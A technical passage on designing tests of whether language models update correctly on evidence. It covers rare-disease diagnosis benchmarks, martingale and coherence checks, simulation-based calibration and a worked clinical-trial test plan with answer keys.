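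Scores also depend on which rare diseases a test includes. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 15 studies. Language models ranked the right disease first in 52.0% of cases on RareBench and 21.7% on the collection behind the 5,213 cases. Ultra-rare diseases, defined here as affecting fewer than one person in a million, made up 29% of RareBench's diseases and 53% of the other collection's. The tests differ in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. None of the studies followed new patients to see whether the diagnoses proved correct.

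A test that covers more diseases can still reward a model for ignoring prevalence if most of those diseases appear equally often. *KlinikeBench* (2026) has 333 diagnostic tasks from 17 clinical areas. Of its 304 different diagnoses, 278 appear only once, so a common disease is usually no more likely to be the answer than an uncommon one.

In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test that does count false alarms, with 42,836 cases of rare disease and 114,689 other cases. Their screening model uses only what a doctor would know at a first visit to estimate the risk that the patient has any rare disease. It gave a patient with a rare disease a higher risk than a patient without one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for GPT-5. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 77.8% of patients with a rare disease and 6.5% of the others, and 82% of its alarms were correct.

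That 82% depends on how common rare diseases are in the collection, where they make up 27% of cases. Chen and colleagues put the share of the population with any rare disease at 3.5% to 5.9%. If it is 4% among patients at an ordinary clinic, 400 out of 10,000 have a rare disease, and the model would flag 311 of them along with 624 other patients. Only a third of its alarms would be correct. This assumes the 6.5% false alarm rate would hold at the clinic, although the test cases came from published reports and hospital records instead of routine visits. For four out of five alarms to be correct there, the model would have to flag the same share of patients with rare diseases but only about 0.8% of everyone else.

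## How to test whether a model defers correctly

The most common flaw in tests of deference is that their documents are all true or all false, so a model that always believes or always rejects documents can get full marks. The counts below are invented and cover 200 questions. On 100 of them, a true document corrects the model's wrong memory, and on the other 100, a false document contradicts a correct memory.

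| Model (invented counts) | Follows true documents | Follows false documents | Score, true documents only | Score, false documents only | Score, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Believes nothing | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Judges each document | 85 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Only the combined test ranks the third model first. But it records only which answer the model chose, so a tester who wants to know whether the model adjusted its confidence by the right amount has to measure the probabilities it assigns to the answers.

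### Six properties and how to check them

Correct deference has several properties that a tester can check separately. The thresholds below are reasonable starting points, and the tester should set their final values before the first run.

| Property | Procedure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger evidence and better sources move the answer further | Attribute the same claim to sources with stated accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% | The change in log odds rises with the log likelihood ratio, with a slope of 0.9 to 1.1 |
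| Irrelevant text does not move the answer | Replace the evidence with a neutral passage of the same length | The 95% interval for the average absolute shift, beyond ordinary variation between runs, stays below 0.1 in log odds |
| Prior log odds carry a weight of one | Vary the prior and hold the evidence fixed | The slope of final on prior log odds is 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Order does not matter for exchangeable data | Shuffle the same observations | No ordering shifts the average answer by more than two percentage points |
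| A repeated document counts once | Compare one report, two copies of it, and two independent reports | The copy adds nothing and the independent report adds its full factor |
| Stated intervals cover the truth as often as they claim | Ask for 80% intervals on questions with known answers | About 80% contain the answer, within sampling error |

Checking only the direction of the model's response is too weak a test of the first property. With four options and evenly spread errors, a source's answer should multiply the odds of that option by 4.5 if the source is right 60% of the time, by 9 if it is right 75% of the time, and by 27 if it is right 90% of the time. A model that multiplied them by 2, 2.1 and 2.2 would respond in the right direction but barely use the source's accuracy.

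A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough to show that a model ignores irrelevant text, because a small test can miss a real shift in its responses. The confidence interval for the shift has to be both narrow and close to zero. *Same Answer, Different Future* used a passage about a quiet town library as its irrelevant text.

The prior weight is estimated as a slope, and random error in the measured prior flattens that slope even for a perfect reasoner. If true prior log odds vary across questions with a standard deviation of 2 and the measurement adds error with a standard deviation of 1, the expected slope is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, rather than 1. Kawada and Kellis, who found weights well below one, avoided sampling error by reading the probability of each answer directly from the model. A tester who has to sample answers should measure the prior twice and use the difference between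 the measurements to estimate the error.

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Koopman, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of repetition: the recurrence of a piece of information, the repetition of its wording, and the number of sources that attest to it. A test should vary these separately.

Coverage is also easy to game. A model could answer "0% to 100%" on four questions out of five and give a very narrow interval on the fifth, and its 80% intervals would still cover the truth 80% of the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) therefore scores intervals by width as well as coverage. For an 80% interval, the standard interval score is the width plus ten times the distance of any miss, and lower scores are better. If the truth is 55%, an interval from 20% to 50% scores 80, slightly better than the 90 for an interval from 5% to 95%. In that study, the models' coverage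 mostly fell short, levelling off well below the target as the stated confidence rose.

Small tests need suitable error bars. If all 20 intervals in a test contain the true value, the usual normal approximation gives a coverage of 100% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a better formula for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the normal approximation can perform very badly below 50 items.

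### The martingale test

Another kind of test needs no answer key. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, have a model continue a dataset and check whether its own invented data change its mind. Suppose 15 of 50 patients in a trial have responded. Under a flat prior, the probability that patient 51 responds is 16/52, or 31%. The model then generates outcomes for patients 51 to 59 and predicts patient 60. Any one set of invented outcomes will move that prediction, but averaged over many sets it must still be 31%, because the model has learned nothing new about the drug. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*:

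P(next patient responds | data) = average of P(later patient responds | data, generated outcomes)

A second check is whether one generated outcome affects the predictions for the others equally. If patient 55 responds, the chance of a response should rise by the same amount for patient 56 and patient 70. A third check is whether the spread of the generated futures shrinks at a known rate as real data accumulate.

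Falck and colleagues tested whether models continue a sequence as a Bayesian program would. When given 50 coin flips and asked to generate 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of such a program, although GPT-4 often did not. When asked for 100 more, more of the models fell outside that range. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

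The long continuations are weaker evidence for that than the short ones. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it will go off track in about 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones, however well it weighs evidence. Falck and colleagues raise this problem and rely mainly on short continuations. The models they tested are also all old now.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions, asking Llama-3.1-8B to answer each one repeatedly in a single sequence. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five independently sampled answers removed most of the drift. But a stable average is only one requirement of the martingale property, and a model can settle on a wrong answer.

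The martingale test can miss even a model that ignores the evidence. A model that ignored the 50 patients and always predicted a 50% response rate would pass the first two checks, because nothing it generated would change its prediction. A model that updated correctly from a far too strong prior would also pass.

### Bayesian only on average

Shuffling coin flips often changes a model's prediction, which a Bayesian reasoner's would not. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept this and ask how much it costs. They measure the cost with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Bayesian prediction b to the model's prediction q, which is the extra penalty the model expects under a logarithmic score. For a random ordering, it splits into two parts:

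average divergence of single orderings = divergence of the averaged prediction + cost of ordering

The part of the penalty due to ordering is never negative. Suppose the right probability is 70%, and the model gives 60% when the heads come first and 80% when they come last. The average of the two predictions is exactly right, so the part due to error in the average is zero. The whole penalty, which averages 0.036 bits across the two orderings, comes from using one ordering instead of averaging the predictions from both.

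In practice the penalties were often small. After 256 flips, the total penalty was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version, with a 1% uniform guess mixed into the predictions. On questions with 3 to 60 pieces of supporting text, the penalty from ordering was 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy was 70.1% when predictions were averaged over 16 orderings of the examples and 69.9% without averaging. The averaged prediction got 359 questions wrong, and 319 of those were wrong in every ordering.

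This is a good reply to the claim that any order effect proves a model useless as a Bayesian predictor. It helps a user less, because a user sees one ordering and gets one answer. A close match after 256 flips is also weak evidence about the prior, because by then the Bayesian prediction and the raw frequency are nearly identical. After four flips they differ, and Qwen2.5-7B's averaged prediction was closer to the Bayesian one by 0.13 bits. Sparse data are therefore a much better test of how a model combines prior and evidence.

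A tester should shuffle only items that have no natural order. In a conversation, a later message may correct an earlier one, and a model that ignored their order would be wrong. When Chlon and colleagues made the first example special and then removed the model's information about the examples' positions, its average loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66.

### The Bayesian coherence coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, check whether a model's updates match its own likelihoods. One of their prompts concerns a speaker's favourite author, who might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They measure three things in separate runs: the probability of each author before the evidence, the probability of each after it, and the probability of the sentence given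 each author. For two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x,

expected update = log[ P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂) ]

observed update = log[ P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) ] − log[ P(c₁) / P(c₂) ]

The *Bayesian coherence coefficient* is the correlation between the two over many cases (6,460 in this test). It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for Qwen2.5-14B, and mostly rose with model size.

The correlation between observed and expected updates ignores their scale, so a model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. The slope of observed on expected updates does reflect scale, and it should also be 1. In the models Imran and colleagues tabulated, the slope was between 0.30 and 0.48, so the observed updates were less than half the expected size. Noise in the measured likelihoods could account for part of this, as it does with the prior weight. The slope was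 also lower for evidence that the model found less probable.

The coefficient also does not isolate the prior weight. If a model gives its prior a weight of 0.4, the observed update contains an extra term, −0.6 times the prior log odds, which lowers the correlation just as random noise would. And because the likelihoods are the model's own, a model that thought Shakespeare was the keener social observer could update accordingly and still score well. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) therefore calls the coefficient a self-consistency measure. The paper applies it both to beliefs that models state and to beliefs read from their internal activity.

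This limit applies to every test of coherence. Suppose a model assigns a prior of one in a trillion to any surprising event that happened after its training ended. It can combine that prior with news reports correctly, pass the martingale test, score 1 on the coefficient, and still deny that US forces captured Maduro.

### Simulation-based calibration

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) set out the current form of a check that statisticians use on software that computes posteriors. To apply it to a language model, a tester could draw a true response rate from the Beta(2, 18) prior and simulate five patients at that rate. In each of nine separate conversations, the tester gives the model the prior and the five results and asks for a random draw from the posterior. The tester then counts how many of the nine draws fall below the true rate. If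 the model's posterior is correct, all ten possible counts, from 0 to 9, are equally likely, so 1,000 repetitions should give about 100 of each. Too many 0s and 9s mean that the posterior is too narrow, and too many counts at only one end mean that it is shifted.

The check works because, once the data are fixed, the true rate and the model's draws should come from the same distribution. This match holds only on average over the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns against judging a method by one simulated truth, partly because a correct 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time.

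In its usual form, the check passes a model that ignores the patients and draws from the prior every time, which is the failure a test of deference should catch. The model passes because the true rate is also a draw from the prior, so all the counts remain equally likely. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) fix this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* by ranking a quantity that depends on the data as well as the rate. For instance, the tester can compute how probable the five observed results are under each draw and under the true rate. The true rate produced those results, so it tends to make them more probable than draws from the prior do, and the counts cluster at one end.

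The check has two gaps. First, it rarely tests cases where the prior and the data conflict, because with Beta(2, 18), fewer than 2% of simulated trials have three or more responders. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by starting from the posterior for the observed data, which concentrates the simulations on similar cases. The second gap, which is harder to close, is that simulated data cannot show whether the assumptions describe the real world, as Modrák and colleagues point out.

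### The conflict grid

A company planning a clinical trial simulates it with an increasingly wrong prior, and the same method can test a language model. The tester varies the true gap between prior and evidence from none to large and plots the model's error beside the errors of simple strategies. The table lists root-mean-square errors in percentage points for five patients and a prior centred on 10%. The mixture starts with 80% of its weight on Beta(2, 18) and 20% on a flat prior.

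| True response rate | Always answer 10% | Always give the raw rate | Beta(2, 18) alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 13 | 3 | 6 |
| 20% | 10 | 18 | 9 | 11 |
| 30% | 20 | 20 | 17 | 16 |
| 40% | 30 | 22 | 24 | 21 |
| 60% | 50 | 22 | 40 | 25 |
| 80% | 70 | 18 | 56 | 22 |

At a true rate of 30%, the four strategies are within four points of each other, so testing only at that rate would barely distinguish them. They differ more at the ends of the grid. The curve keeps climbing for a model that trusts its prior too much, and a model that trusts the evidence too much does badly at the top of the table, where the prior is right.

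If the prompt states an 80% chance that the earlier patients are relevant, the mixture is the Bayesian answer. It has the lowest expected squared error when averaged over true rates weighted by their prior probabilities, but other strategies can do better in individual rows. The raw rate beats it by three points at 60%, and the prior beats it by six at 10%. A good model's curve should therefore lie close to the mixture's, and a model that beats the mixture in one row will usually do worse than it in another.

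### A complete test plan

The five-patient trial also makes a complete test. Each prompt describes an invented drug for an invented disease, so the model has as little as possible to remember. In the prompt, every response rate from 0% to 100% starts out equally likely, and one of 18 earlier patients responded. The prompt gives the chance that the new clinic's patients have the same disease subtype, and specifies that if they don't, every response rate is again equally likely. It then gives the results for five new patients. The model has to estimate the clinic's response rate and give an 80% interval.

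The chance of a shared subtype takes three values and the number of responders six, which makes 18 combinations. The correct estimates are:

| Chance of the same subtype | No new patients | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 9% | 18% | 34% | 54% | 71% | 86% |
| 80% | 18% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 47% | 69% | 86% |
| 95% | 12% | 8% | 13% | 19% | 33% | 62% | 85% |

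The main rule is that the model passes if, in all 18 combinations, the 95% interval for its average error against this key lies within five percentage points of zero. If its answers vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that is right on average would pass any one combination 94% of the time with 60 differently worded scenarios per combination, but would pass all 18 only 36% of the time. With 100 scenarios per combination, it would pass all 18 about 96% of the time, and a model that was off by five points in one combination would have less than a 3% chance of passing that combination. The plan therefore uses 100 scenarios per combination, or 1,800 prompts in total. A pilot with separate scenarios should first check the 10-point assumption.

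Each simple strategy fails in some cases. The raw rate is eight or nine percentage points too low when nobody responds. With an 80% chance of a shared subtype, using Beta(2, 18) alone passes with zero or one responder but fails with two or more.

Another 1,200 conversations measure the prior weight, which is the slope of the model's final log odds against the stated prior log odds, with the number of responders held fixed. In each conversation, the model gives the probability that the new patients share the subtype. These conversations use only zero to three responders, which keeps the right answers between 9% and 99%, because an answer rounded to 0% has no finite log odds. With three responders, raising the stated chance from 50% to 95% should raise the final probability from 9% to 65%. With a prior weight of 0.4, it would rise only to 24%. The model passes if the slope is between 0.9 and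 1.1. If answers scatter by one unit of log odds, 1,200 conversations are enough to estimate the slope to within about 0.05.

This question should go in a separate conversation because asking a model for one probability can change the others it gives. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that models changed their other probabilities when asked for likelihoods first, but people did not.

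The tester can check the model's stated intervals without simulating true values, because the exact posterior gives the probability inside each one. With three responders and an 80% chance of a shared subtype, an interval from 30% to 65% looks sensible but contains only 45% of the probability. For each such combination, the stated intervals should contain 75% to 85% of the probability on average.

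The controls use another 1,000 prompts. Each comparison uses the same 100 scenarios on both sides so that differences in wording cancel out, and the five-point rule applies again.

- With no new patients, the answers should match the first column of the key (300 prompts). If they don't, the model has misread the prior, and its later errors say little about how it updates.
- With a neutral passage in place of the results, the answers should stay the same (300 prompts).
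- With three responders listed first or last and an 80% chance of a shared subtype, the estimate should be 47% both times (200 prompts).
- With the three-responder report printed twice, it should still be 47%. If the second report instead covers five other patients at the same clinic, three of whom responded, it should be 56% (200 prompts).

The total is 4,000 prompts for each model and setting. The tester should run the model as people will use it, with reasoning and code turned on or off to match, and should write down the rules and any predictions beforehand. *Same Answer, Different Future* derived seven predictions from small models and fixed them before running larger ones.

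The tester can also draw the model's curve on the conflict grid without running more prompts, because the 80% row gives the model's answers for each number of responders and the binomial formula gives the chance of each number at any true rate.

Passing this test would show that the model can do the calculation when the prompt supplies every number. A second version should put the same patients in a doctor's email that says the new patients "probably" have the same subtype. If "probably" means anywhere from 50% to 95%, the right estimate is between 33% and 54% after three responders, and 85% or 86% after five. An answer of 20% or 60% after three would be wrong for any value in that range. A third version, with a real drug and disease, would show whether the model's learned prior also influences its estimate. Replacing the drug's description with another drug's, as in the regression experiments,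 would help show what that prior is based on.

### When nobody knows the right posterior

Most real questions have no answer key, but one substitute is a posterior calculated from the model's own numbers. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for its prior and the other quantities in Bayes' rule, calculates the posterior they imply, and compares it with the posterior the model states. These numbers can be inconsistent. For example, a prior of 50%, an 80% chance of the evidence if the claim is true, and a 30% chance of the evidence overall imply a posterior of 133%, which *BASIL* caps at 100%. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that the numbers are more consistent when the model is asked for all of them in one conversation. However, this lets earlier answers influence later ones.

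A related check compares a model's current estimate with the estimates it says it would give after each possible result of a test. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 30%, says that a positive test would make it 60% and a negative one 20%, and thinks the two results equally likely. The average of 60% and 20% is 40%, so at least one of the four numbers is wrong. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) combines a check of this kind with a check of whether a model's actions match its stated beliefs. The second check is useful because consistent probabilities are of little use if the model acts on something else.

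He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for a pattern across many questions. If a model updates properly, nobody should be able to predict the direction of its next change from its current belief. They fit the line

change in belief = β₀ + M × prior belief

and call the slope M the *Martingale Score*. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. At a score of 0.1, a model that starts at 80% will on average move five points further upward than one that starts at 30%. Of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject that used step-by-step reasoning, 51 had positive scores. The average was 0.04 for forecasting questions and 0.10 for disputed questions of value. In forecasting, where the outcomes later became known, scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions.

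Another language model rated the beliefs expressed in each answer, which adds noise. Independent errors in the prior ratings push this slope down, so they can't explain the positive scores, but they could make a model with this tendency score near zero. A model that never updates its beliefs scores exactly zero, as does a perfect Bayesian. He and colleagues studied how models reason about a question more than how they respond to new outside evidence, so a test of deference would have to add documents.

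Where the truth eventually comes out, a tester can score the model's probabilities directly. For example, the tester can choose events from after the model's training ended, ask for the probability of each with and without the news reports available at the time, and wait for the outcomes. A single outcome doesn't show what the right probability was, but over many questions a logarithmic score is lowest on average for the probabilities that best fit the evidence. Unlike a test of coherence, it also penalises a bad prior. The test set needs false and mistaken reports as well as true ones, in roughly the proportions that users will meet, or a model that believes every report will again score best.
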